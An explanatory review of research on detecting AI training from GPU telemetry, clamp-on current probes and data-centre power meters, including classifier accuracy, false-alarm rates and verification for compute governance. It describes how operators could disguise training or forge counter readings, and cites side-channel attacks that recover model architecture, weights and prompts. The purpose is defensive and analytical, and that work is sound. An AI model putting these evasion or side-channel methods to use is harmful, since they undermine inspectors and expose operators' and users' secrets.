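Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, asked whether a given GPU is training a model, the question that matters for rules on training. They collected 1,404 runs of 149 programs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200 with 192 GB.

| Type of work | Programs | Runs | What the runs included |
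|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 93 | 867 | Image and text models, LoRA, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs, and 421 runs disguised as other work |
| Inference | 40 | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion parameters, image classification, image generation and speech recognition |
| Other | 16 | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, graphics and video, and idle GPUs |

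Each 30-second window yields 166 features. These include 13 statistics for every counter, such as the mean, the spread and the highest value. Other features measure how closely a reading resembles one from a few seconds earlier, how fast memory use is growing, whether the power draw repeats at a regular interval and how much of the time the GPU is idle.

A forest of 400 decision trees then estimates the probability that the window shows training. A regulator worried about missing a training run can set a low threshold for flagging, while a cloud company that doesn't want to bother honest customers can set a higher one.

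The version designed for practical use classifies work in two stages. The first forest uses every feature to separate AI from other work. The second separates AI work into training and inference, without using the average, highest and lowest values of power, memory and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari left these out so that the forest would not simply memorise the levels typical of certain models and chips.

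The scores given earlier (98.21% accuracy, 98.90% recall and a 3.06% false-alarm rate) come from the paper's main test. Each run's windows were used either to train the classifier or to test it, never both, which avoids the weakness in the MIT comparison. The paper presents the scores as a baseline for undisguised work, but the test used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included at least 413 of the disguised ones. For most of these, the classifier had probably learned from other runs of the same program. On undisguised programs it had never seen, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Deliberate disguise lowered detection to 43–87% in the hardest cases, where the classifier had not seen the disguise method before, but it also slowed the operator's training somewhat.

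XGBoost, which builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, did about as well as the random forest, reaching 98.14%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached only 89.81%. The gap of about eight percentage points suggests that combinations of features matter. For example, a given amount of variation in power might point to training when memory use is growing and to something else when memory use is flat.

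### New chips and new programs

The classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, with each of the nine left out in turn. It made no mistakes on eight of them and scored 99.80% on the other, the B200. These results are better than some from tests within a single GPU model, where accuracy was 95.14% on the laptop card and 97.57% on the RTX 5090, a consumer card. An unfamiliar chip should not be easier to classify than a familiar one, so the higher scores probably come from the training data, which still included many of the same programs, recorded on other chips, and was much larger overall. The test therefore shows that the classifier can handle new hardware, but it shows less about how well it handles new programs.

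Memory size may partly explain why a classifier trained only on a consumer card did so much worse on data-centre chips. The consumer cards have 6 to 32 GB and the data-centre chips 40 to 192 GB, so a decision tree that learned to split programs by whether they use more than 5 GB would put almost every program on an H100 in the same branch.

Rahman and Tajdari consider this failure irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect data from many types of chip. That seems right for NVIDIA hardware, which anyone with enough money can rent. It is less certain for accelerators that a country designs itself and does not share. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020.

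They also tested only single servers with up to eight GPUs. In a large synchronous run, waiting for other servers should create longer pauses, which might make training easier to recognise, but they have no multi-server data to confirm this.

### How much of the work power does

The 98% score used nine counters, and only about 20 of the 166 features come directly from power, so power alone might not reach 98%. Rahman and Tajdari published neither a ranking of the features nor a score for power alone, so power's contribution has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

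Tang and colleagues published a ranking of the features they used to tell neural networks apart. The most useful was how GPU utilisation varied together with a second reading, which they call CPU utilisation. This test used only GPU data, so the second reading was probably GPU memory utilisation. The variance of GPU utilisation ranked second and the variance of power third. Power and utilisation usually rise and fall together, so a decision tree that has already used one gains little from the other, and power could rank third while still containing most of the same information.

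When Rahman and Tajdari shortened the classifier's window from 30 seconds to five, accuracy fell only from 98.21% to 98.15%. Five readings, one second apart, cannot show the rhythm of iterations that repeat about once a second, and on an H100 the ordinary power query may already have averaged that rhythm away. The classifier must therefore get most of its accuracy from something else, probably the counters' levels, how much they vary and how they change together.

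Memory use may help distinguish training from inference, because training has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, and inference needs neither. Two of the features measure how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds of a job and how long it takes to level off. These would not help an inspector who starts watching in the third week of a run. They may also matter more in this collection than in practice, because the average run lasted less than three minutes and start-up was a large part of it.

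Rahman and Tajdari also attribute their good results on servers with several GPUs to the classifier learning to recognise traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. However, none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, and the two traffic counters cover only the connection between each GPU and its host computer. The classifier could have picked up side effects of NVLink traffic, such as changes in power or utilisation, but not the traffic itself.

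*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) provides more direct evidence about power, describing tests on a single GPU with frequent power readings and no other counters. The classifier learned the pattern of training only from Llama-family language models, then measured how far other traces were from that pattern. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to it. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were further away. BERT, an older type of language model with a different training task, was near the boundary.

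Power alone therefore helps identify the type of work, at least on one chip. But a detector that classifies the training of an image classifier as outside the pattern is recognising the training of certain language models, not weight updates in general. It could help an inspector confirm that a declared language-model run is what the operator says it is, but an inspector using it to look for any undeclared training would miss some.

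The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic does not reliably distinguish training from other workloads either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and in 101 of them this ratio fell within the range they had measured for training. This overlap was one reason they used changes in the counters over time as well as their levels.

### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari call energy a fundamental constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. However, their factor of three is for energy per token, which can't be calculated from power readings without a token count.

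Suppose a model uses 0.2 joules per token in inference and 0.6 in training. A GPU that draws 600 W can then process 3,000 tokens a second in inference or 1,000 in training. The average power is the same in both cases. To detect the difference in energy per token, an inspector would need to know how many tokens the GPU had processed, and that number would normally come from the operator's own logs.

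Later versions of the classifier include cumulative energy as a feature. Over a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is average power multiplied by the number of seconds, so it gives no information beyond average power. Over a whole run, it also reflects how long the run lasted, which can be the same for training and inference. The forest that separates training from inference does not use average power, so its success is not evidence for the energy argument.

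Rahman and Tajdari also cite Microsoft's finding that inference clusters use less power than training clusters, but a busy inference server can draw about as much as a training server.

The argument works better as an upper limit on how much training could have taken place. At 0.6 joules per token, a GPU that draws 600 W for a day can train on at most about 86 million tokens, however the operator shapes the trace. This limit could help with compute accounting if the inspector has a reliable lower bound on the energy per token, but it would not show that the GPU had trained anything.

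### When training is rare

In the earlier example, where only 1% of observations were training, about three in four of this classifier's flags would be wrong. That share falls sharply as training becomes more common.

If p is the share of observations that are training, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = pR / [pR + (1 − p)F]

Suppose that a regulator checks 10,000 GPUs once each. With R = 0.989 and F = 0.0306, the results are:

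| Share that is training | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

The same classifier could thus be useful in a mixed cluster, where training is common, but give mostly false flags at a site that has promised to run only inference, which is where an inspector would most want to use it.

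The regulator can improve the odds by testing each GPU in more than one window. If errors in different windows are independent, each flag multiplies the odds that a GPU is training by R/F, or about 32. If 1% of GPUs are training, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 1 to 3 after one flag, 10 to 1 after two and 340 to 1 after three. If the regulator acts only on GPUs flagged in all three windows, the list keeps about 97 of the 100 training GPUs and wrongly includes an average of 0.3 others.

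Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. In the main test, each 30-second window starts 15 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. Waiting a minute between windows would remove the overlap, but both windows would still come from the same program on the same chip, and an inference program that looks like training now will probably still look like training a minute later.

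Suppose instead that 1% of the GPUs doing other work look like training in every window, and that random errors account for the rest of the 3.06%. After three flags, the random errors have almost disappeared, but the list still wrongly includes 99 GPUs alongside the 97 that are training. Further checks with the same classifier would not remove them, so the regulator would need a different kind of evidence, such as the code.

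The published false-alarm rate of 3.06% is calculated per window, so it could reflect scattered errors or a few programs that the classifier consistently gets wrong. The dataset has 537 runs of inference and other work. If all the runs were the same length, about 16 runs with every window misclassified would account for the entire rate.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which programs are in the collection. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test servers that answer many users at once, although this is the main work of a commercial inference cluster. Their collection includes 34 runs on idle GPUs, which should be easy to label. The rate in a real data centre could therefore be higher or lower than 3%, and a regulator would have to measure it there before relying on the figures in the table.

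### Trusting the counters

Counter readings pass through the GPU's firmware, the driver, NVIDIA's management library and a monitoring program on the host computer before they reach an inspector. Someone who controls the machine could return invented values or replay real ones from an earlier, permitted job. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the false readings would look like inference.

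Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections that their experiments do not include. A tamper-resistant path would carry the readings out of the chip before the operator's software could change them. The chip would also sign the readings with a secret key held in its hardware, and include a fresh random number from the inspector so that the operator could not pass off an old recording as new. The hardware would check the monitoring software before starting it, to prevent the operator from substituting a classifier that labels everything as inference. Until accelerators have these features, an inspector cannot treat the counter readings as independent evidence, because they are in effect reported by the operator.

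A cloud company is in a better position because it owns the machines, but Patel and colleagues describe how it often loses fast access to the counters when a customer rents a virtual machine. To read all nine counters once a second, it would have to run its monitor inside the customer's virtual machine or change how it rents out GPUs.

Rahman has since started a follow-up project that will test sensors outside the chip instead. According to its Manifund funding page, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, someone could falsify the chip's own readings by exploiting weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries or in any operating system that runs alongside the workload.

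In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues avoid the manufacturer's counters. They assume that neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy, and run their own measurement programs on the GPU. The timing of these programs changes when other work competes for the GPU's arithmetic units or memory. The method mainly gives evidence that a chip is busy, and they present it as a complement to other checks.

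Untrusted counters can still help research. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that public computing centres publish labelled counter readings from AI runs, starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200s on which researchers are developing an open language model. Data from such a cluster would extend Rahman and Tajdari's collection, which has no run on more than eight GPUs. The post acknowledges that a voluntary scheme would mostly cover operators whom nobody suspects.

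An outside meter can check one of the nine counters. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own. Across 12 undisguised workloads and an idle period, the relationship was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

with a typical error of 38 W. The slope is close to 1, so the GPU reported changes in its power fairly accurately, and an operator who invented power readings would have to keep them consistent with the plug. There is no equally simple outside check on memory use, utilisation or clock speed, which probably account for much of the classifier's accuracy.

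## Current probes clamped to a single accelerator

A probe clamped around an accelerator's supply cable gives an inspector readings that never pass through the operator's software, but it measures only the changing current instead of nine counters. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether that signal is enough to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on labelled examples of training, inference and other work. Kimpson recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged everything that looked different. Both studies used an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own supply cable, at the same hosting company.

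### What the coil reads and what it misses

The probe in both studies is a Rogowski coil, a thin, flexible coil of wire that closes into a ring around the cable. Current in the cable produces a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

V = −(μ₀NA / l) · dI/dt

Here N is the number of turns, A the area of one turn, l the length of the coil, μ₀ a physical constant, and dI/dt the rate at which the current changes. A circuit integrates this voltage over time to give a signal proportional to the changing part of the current, at 50 millivolts per ampere for this probe. The ring goes only around the positive wires, because the current in the return wires flows the other way and would cancel the field.

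The probe's output voltage is zero when the current is constant (dI/dt = 0), even if the card is drawing a steady 50 A (600 W at 12 V). If the current ripples by ±5 A, the output swings by ±0.25 V, whether the average current is 20 A or 50 A. The probe therefore cannot measure how much energy a card uses.

Its range also starts at 34 Hz, so it barely responds to the slow rise and fall of an iteration that repeats once a second. An analyst can recover that rhythm indirectly, because the fast ripple is stronger in some phases of an iteration than in others. Gargiulo and Kulp calculate the typical size of the ripple in every 2 ms of the recording. The resulting curve, called the envelope, follows the phases of the iteration.

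The clamp also misses power the card draws through its motherboard slot. According to Yang and colleagues, the slot can supply up to 75 W and the newest cable connector up to 600 W, so up to a ninth of the total could bypass the probe. Many data-centre accelerators are modules on a shared board with no cable of their own, so an inspector would have to measure their current elsewhere.

### Seventeen language models on one card

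Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, including two mixture-of-experts models. Each model ran inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation. They recorded each model ten times on each of these tasks and reloaded it every time so the state left by one run could not affect the next. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms, copying memory and leaving the card idle. This gave 930 five-second traces, with about ten million readings a second.

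Their classifier uses the same two-stage random forest design as Rahman and Tajdari's. Of its 30 features, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies and eight describe the envelope, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the overall size of the signal, which is sensible because power levels vary so much within each type of work.

When Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on models they had left out of its training data, it reached 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955. 510 of the 930 traces are of training runs, so a classifier that always predicted "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

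The inference traces contain only forward passes over batches of text, as in prefill, with the same batch size and text length as fine-tuning for each model. This makes the two harder to tell apart in one respect, because both keep the arithmetic units busy. But the traces omit decode, which takes up much of a commercial server's time. Every program ran in a continuous loop, without irregular pauses to wait for users. Only one card was used, so the traces also lack the communication phase of a large synchronous run.

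### Why the optimiser update stands out

Without that communication phase, the optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. Forward and backward passes both consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, so they produce similar ripple. Memory speed, rather than computing speed, should limit the update, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that the current is much quieter during the update.

The quiet phase might last roughly 33 ms on an H100 for a model with 8 billion parameters, if its weights, gradients and two running averages are all 16-bit numbers. The update must read 64 GB and write 48 GB, and the H100's memory transfers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The card's built-in sensor could miss most or all of such a short dip in power, while a probe that takes ten million readings a second would record it in detail. The dip would be shorter in a large run that divides the update among many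 accelerators, because each would handle only part of the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp measure the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20 ms average of the ripple) / (median ripple)

If the ripple normally measures 5 A and falls to 1.5 A, the depth is 0.7. A steady series of forward passes gives a depth near zero. An idle card can also produce a deep dip, but the remaining frequencies differ. The ripple that remains during an update is mostly below 10 kHz, while an idle card's signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz.

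Nearly all the signal from AI work is below about 20 kHz. Higher frequencies account for a median of 0.4% of the signal's power in forward passes, backward passes and inference, and 1.5% in optimiser updates. The phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Similarly, Kimpson found that 99.3% of the variance in a much smaller model's training trace was below 20 kHz.

The length of individual calculations probably explains part of this. Multiplying eight sequences of 512 tokens by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 137 billion operations, or 0.14 ms at the H100's peak rate. A card doing these multiplications one after another would start a new one about 7,000 times a second. Smaller calculations finish sooner, but the card's capacitors and voltage regulators smooth out the fastest changes in power before they reach the cable.

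### What happens with slower sampling

If the useful signal is below 20 kHz, an inspector should not need ten million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this by reducing the sampling rate of their recordings and training the classifier again:

| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
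| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Accuracy at the slowest sampling rate, 1/256 of the original, was only two percentage points lower than at the original rate. It was also higher than at 76,000 readings a second, so some of the differences between rows are probably due to chance. Sampling at 38,000 readings a second captures frequencies up to 19 kHz (the Nyquist limit), which includes almost the whole signal.

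Sampling more slowly makes the method more practical because it produces less data. At two bytes per reading, each accelerator produces about 20 MB a second at the original rate and about 76 kB at the slowest. For 10,000 accelerators, the total would fall from 195 GB a second to less than 1 GB. The slowest rate is still thousands of times faster than a typical facility meter's, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work with meters that read many chips at ten readings a second.

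Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. A classifier not trained on the disguise it was tested against detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra test for the dip.

### Learning only the declared work

A classifier trained on an inspector's own machines may not work on a rival's because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the rival may use different chips, software and models. This is partly why they propose that the inspector record permitted work on the rival's machines, with temporary access to the code, and compare later readings with those recordings. If the readings stop matching, or if the rival wants to run something new, the inspector looks at the code again.

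They left several questions open, including how stable such recordings would be from day to day and how well the recordings would separate permitted work from everything else. Kimpson tested the idea on 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The declared work was idling, prefill and decode. The other recordings contained training, both open and hidden, and non-AI programs.

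Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features similar to those of Gargiulo and Kulp. An isolation forest then learned from the declared work alone. This algorithm builds many trees that split the data at random points until each window is on its own. An unusual window needs fewer splits to separate it from the rest. Its score is

s = 2<sup>−h/c</sup>

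where h is the average number of splits that the window needed and c is the average expected for a random sample of the same size. A window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and stranger ones score closer to 1.

Kimpson scored separate recordings of declared decode and idling and set the threshold for a suspicious window at 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded. A window scores above this if the trees isolate it in less than about two-thirds of the expected number of splits. The monitor checks a new, overlapping window every second and raises an alarm when three of the last five are suspicious.

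The recordings from the test day contain 192 episodes of hidden training within declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That is close to the minimum, since the three suspicious windows needed for an alarm take two to three seconds to arrive. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections only if the monitor flagged few windows in the gaps between episodes, when no training was running. The other 141 episodes set off new alarms.

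The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every kind of disguised training in the study. However, it can fail unnoticed if the recording of the declared work is bad.

### False alarms

The monitor raised no false alarms during declared decode and one while the card was idle. The test included only 0.475 hours of decode, which is too little to show that false alarms are rare. If false alarms occur at random and none appears in E hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is about 3/E per hour. For 0.475 hours, that is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. To show that the rate is below one a day, Kimpson would need about 72 hours of decode without a false alarm.

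The evidence from idling is stronger, with one alarm in 8.35 hours and an upper limit of 0.6 an hour. But at the observed rate, monitors on 10,000 idle accelerators would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour, far too many for inspectors at a large site. They would need a stricter alarm rule or some way to combine alarms from accelerators that the operator says are doing the same job.

The check's false-alarm rate on new prefill is unknown because the test day included no prefill. The check flagged only one of 170 prefill windows in the development recordings, but the forest had been trained on those same windows.

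### A thin margin that moves from day to day

Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap only because the first window of each decode run looks unusual. The lowest score in the hidden training run closest to declared work was 0.658, compared with the threshold of 0.629. When Kimpson resampled the calibration recordings to see how much the threshold might vary, it rose as high as 0.641, still 0.017 below that run's lowest score.

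Another measure of the margin is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random window of hidden training scores higher than a random window of declared decode. The AUC for the closest run was 0.994. That is very good separation, but it comes from one small model with three kinds of declared work. An operator serving dozens of models would have to declare far more, and each addition could widen the range of signals the check accepts. Kimpson did not test how the margin changes as the list of declared work grows.

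Decode was stable when the forest was trained on several days of recordings. Across five runs on four days, the check flagged only five of 850 windows, each the first in its run. Idling varied more, with 0.1% of windows flagged on the test day and 9% the next day. An idle card's signal is weak and may be mostly noise that the recording equipment aliased to lower frequencies, so the card's own behaviour may not have changed that much.

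A short reference recording did much worse. Kimpson fitted a forest to ten windows of decode, taken over about four minutes, and repeated this for three days. On average, the forest flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days and 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. An inspector would probably have to record the same work over several visits.

### When ordinary prefill looks like training

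Kimpson also tested the more usual approach, a classifier that learns from examples of training. One version learned from data from the same card, including the declared work. It also found all 188 hidden episodes, but it raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of decode, partly because its threshold was fragile. Nearly 99% of the declared windows used to set the threshold scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero too. A single vote for training among the second stage's 500 trees was therefore enough to flag any window that the first stage had labelled as AI work.

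Classifiers that had not learned from Kimpson's declared work gave less predictable results. Kimpson built two forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One used only ordinary work, and the other also used examples of disguised training. A further classifier used 300 new recordings that followed their design, made on Kimpson's own card and with the same probe. The table gives the share of declared windows that each detector flagged:

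| Detector | Learned from | Prefill flagged | Decode flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson's check | Declared work only | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Kimpson's classifier | Declared work, training and other work | 4% | 1.5% |
| New recordings of Gargiulo and Kulp's design | Training, inference and other work, same card as Kimpson's | 100% | 0% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings | Ordinary work only | 2.4% | 0% |
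| Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings | Ordinary work and disguised training | 100% | 0% |

The first two prefill figures are the least reliable because Kimpson tested both detectors on the same prefill recordings used to train them. The first three rows use thresholds set on Kimpson's declared work, while the last two use the classifier's default threshold.

The random forest trained on examples of disguised training classified every window of ordinary prefill as training. The forest trained without those examples made few mistakes on prefill but missed one hidden training run completely. An inspector with only Gargiulo and Kulp's data could not have known in advance which of these errors to expect.

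The failure is surprising because the inference examples in those recordings were themselves a kind of prefill. One possible reason is that Kimpson's model was at least 20 times smaller, so its calculations were shorter and the current varied in a different pattern over time. Differences between cards cannot fully explain the failure, since the classifier trained on new recordings from Kimpson's card made the same mistake. Kimpson's versions of the forests were also not exact copies, and his method reached 91% accuracy instead of 97% on Gargiulo and Kulp's traces.

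An overall false-alarm rate can hide this kind of failure. The forest that flagged all the prefill did not flag any of the decode. Because the recordings contain five times as much decode as prefill, its combined false-alarm rate was 16.7%, which passed the check Kimpson had set at 20%. An inspector would need a separate false-alarm rate for each declared workload.

Kimpson's check has a similar weakness. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings of declared work, the check flagged all prefill. But the inspector knows that an alarm means the card is doing something not in the reference recordings. The operator can explain the work, and if the explanation holds up, the inspector can record the work and add it to the reference.

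### Training that leaves the model unchanged

An alarm does not prove that anyone has trained a model. In some of Kimpson's runs, the program carried out training steps but discarded every weight update. The check flagged every window of these runs, just as it did when the program kept the updates.

The current a chip draws depends on the work it does, whether or not the program keeps the result. The forward and backward passes use the same arithmetic either way. A program can also calculate a full optimiser update and then restore the old weights or multiply the change by zero. The chip still fetches the gradients and running averages from memory and processes them, so the current should look almost the same as when the update is kept. To find out whether the weights changed, an inspector would have to compare copies from before and after.

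Kimpson's check also flags undeclared non-AI programs, which scored in the same range as training and kept the monitor in alarm for 99.8% of the time they ran. The classifier fitted to the same card raised no alarm on them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but is not itself evidence of a violation. The operator might have made a mistake in the declaration or had a legitimate reason to depart from it.

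### What else a probe could reveal

A sensor that can distinguish training from inference may also pick up details that an operator wants to keep secret. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable, almost where an inspector would put a clamp. A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution or a normalisation, before it starts the next. Its current drops sharply between steps, which marks their boundaries, and the signal within each step helps to identify its type.

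On one type of GPU, the program correctly identified the type of step for 96.8% of the signal samples. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. A second stage estimated details such as the size of each convolution, with an average accuracy of 96–97%. Seven image classifiers rebuilt from the recovered designs and then trained performed almost as well as the originals.

Maia and colleagues tested older kinds of network on older GPUs, and their method worked best on the types of GPU it was trained on. On other types, accuracy was between 61% and 94%. They also needed to know the input size to recover a network's full design. But a treaty inspector would know the type of accelerator and could record it for weeks, so an operator has good reason to worry that the inspector could recover its model's architecture.

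Other sensors can reveal more:

- Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, recovered the architecture of networks from radio-frequency signals up to 6 m from consumer GPUs, and could do so through walls. They identified layer boundaries with 97.6% accuracy and layer settings with 94.0%.
- Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered weights from a small image network on an NVIDIA Jetson chip. Their probe was almost touching the chip and took 20 billion readings a second. In exploratory tests with a language model on a larger GPU, they detected signals through glass from a metre away.
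- Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, put a probe next to the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, that was running a language model with one billion parameters. They identified which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model had generated with 97.2% accuracy, and could reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts.

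None of these three results comes from a clamp on a data-centre cable. The Raspberry Pi processed one prompt at a time, while a busy accelerator processes many users' tokens together, which would mix their signals. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings to look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. Maia and colleagues' experiments support this for the cable, where the signal depended on the type of operation and the amount of data but not on the data's values.

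Slower sampling could limit what a probe reveals. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 38,000 readings a second, and a device limited to that rate would discard the fine detail that methods like the one in *Kraken* need. The device might still reveal the architecture, because the steps of a large network can last long enough to appear at that rate. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson measured how much their recordings reveal about the models.

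A safer design would analyse the readings inside the sealed device and release only the result. Kimpson's probe produces about 3.2 million bits a second, whereas a monitor that reported only whether each window was suspicious would release one bit per window. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator who knows which tests the inspector will run could also check that the outgoing data contains only their results.

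Even with such a device, Scher and Thiergart's proposal would have a larger privacy problem, because inspectors must see the operator's code while they record the declared work. They suggest that inspectors could live on site for a time with limited contact with their home country, and note that what the inspectors learn may be out of date within months or a couple of years if AI is advancing quickly. But new models would also bring new workloads, and the inspectors would have to see the code again for each workload with a new power signature.

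## Detecting training from a facility meter: simulation results

A meter at a data centre's input measures the combined power of thousands of accelerators. It misses the fine detail that a probe on a single cable records, but it can detect a rhythm the accelerators share. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether that rhythm is enough to tell a site that is training a large model from one that is serving models to users. All their power traces are simulated. The training traces follow the Ko and Zhu model, which leaves out inference. The inference traces come from their own model, which they have not compared with measured power.

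The detector looks for the spectral line that training iterations leave near 1 Hz. The line is hard to find because its frequency changes as the hardware slows down and recovers. Temperature changes alone can shift a run's speed by 1–2% over a day.

### What the simulated meter reads

In each trace, one large job accounts for 90% of the peak power of the site's AI work. Four small training jobs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the last 5%. The large job is training in half of the traces and inference in the other half. Some training is therefore always under way, and the detector's task is to determine whether the large job is training.

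The simulated inference job has a constant load of half its peak power, plus two kinds of fluctuation. Decode adds random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with a typical size of 40% of peak power. This noise grows and shrinks over about five seconds to imitate the uneven work of mixture-of-experts models. Prefill adds short pulses at random times, on average once every 12.5 seconds.

These settings make inference much noisier than it probably is in a large cluster. In Microsoft's inference clusters, power changed by at most 9% of provisioned power within two seconds. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately chose noisy settings and modelled a single serving instance. With 100 independent instances, the fluctuations would partly cancel and be a tenth as large relative to total power. The extra noise makes training harder to detect in the simulation than it might be in practice.

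The simulation also makes the task easier by giving inference no regular rhythm. Real servers can have one, and the fastest turnover of similar requests that Wang and colleagues measured, 0.4 Hz, is within the detector's search band.

To make the training rhythm wander, the simulation multiplies the run's usual cadence by a factor g that changes slowly from one iteration to the next:

g<sub>i</sub> − 1 = 0.98 (g<sub>i−1</sub> − 1) + ε<sub>i</sub>

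Here ε<sub>i</sub> is a small random change. Each iteration keeps 98% of the previous deviation, so a slowdown typically lasts about 50 iterations, or nearly a minute at 1 Hz. The size of the drift is the standard deviation of the cadence, which ranged from 0 to 1.5 Hz in the tests.

### Following a line that moves

The detector is a Viterbi tracker. Engineers developed this method for passive sonar, and astronomers now use it to search for gravitational waves from spinning neutron stars. In both fields, the signal is a faint tone whose pitch changes slowly.

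The tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long and starting eight seconds after the one before. The cadence usually changes little within one frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequencies in the search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.

For each frame, the tracker then compares the strength S of every frequency with the median strength in the band:

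L = ln(S / median)

A contrast L of 0 means the frequency is no stronger than the median, and a contrast of 3 means it is about 20 times as strong. The tracker removes the average power and compares each frame only with itself, so it does not use the overall power level, which is a poor guide to the type of work.

Finally, the tracker looks for a path that passes through one frequency in each frame, collects as much contrast as possible and changes frequency as little as possible. If k<sub>j</sub> is the number of the frequency chosen in frame j, and N is the number of frames, the score is

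V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L<sub>j</sub>(k<sub>j</sub>) − λ Σ |k<sub>j</sub> − k<sub>j−1</sub>| ]

The maximum is over all possible paths. The penalty λ is 1, so a move to the next frequency up or down costs one unit of contrast. Here is a made-up example with four frames and three frequencies:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
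| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A path that stays at 0.8750 Hz totals 6.1 over the four frames, for a score of 6.1/4 = 1.53. One that stays at 0.9375 Hz scores 1.73. The best path starts at 0.8750 Hz and moves up after the second frame. It totals 3.0 + 2.8 + 3.1 + 2.9 = 11.8. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for the move leaves 10.8, for a score of 10.8/4 = 2.70.

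Random noise scores much lower. Suppose the strongest frequency has a contrast of 1.5 in every frame but jumps four steps between frames. A path that followed it through four frames would gain 6 from contrast and lose 12 to the penalty for jumps. A path that stayed at one frequency might gain 1.5 once and almost nothing in the other frames, for a score of about 0.4.

With 23 frequencies and 36 frames there are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, but the tracker finds the exact best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons. At each frame it keeps only the best path that ends at each frequency, and extends those to the next frame.

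### How often it detects training

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of the traces dominated by inference would raise a false alarm. One example of pure inference scored 0.73. They then tested 200 traces of each kind at each level of drift.

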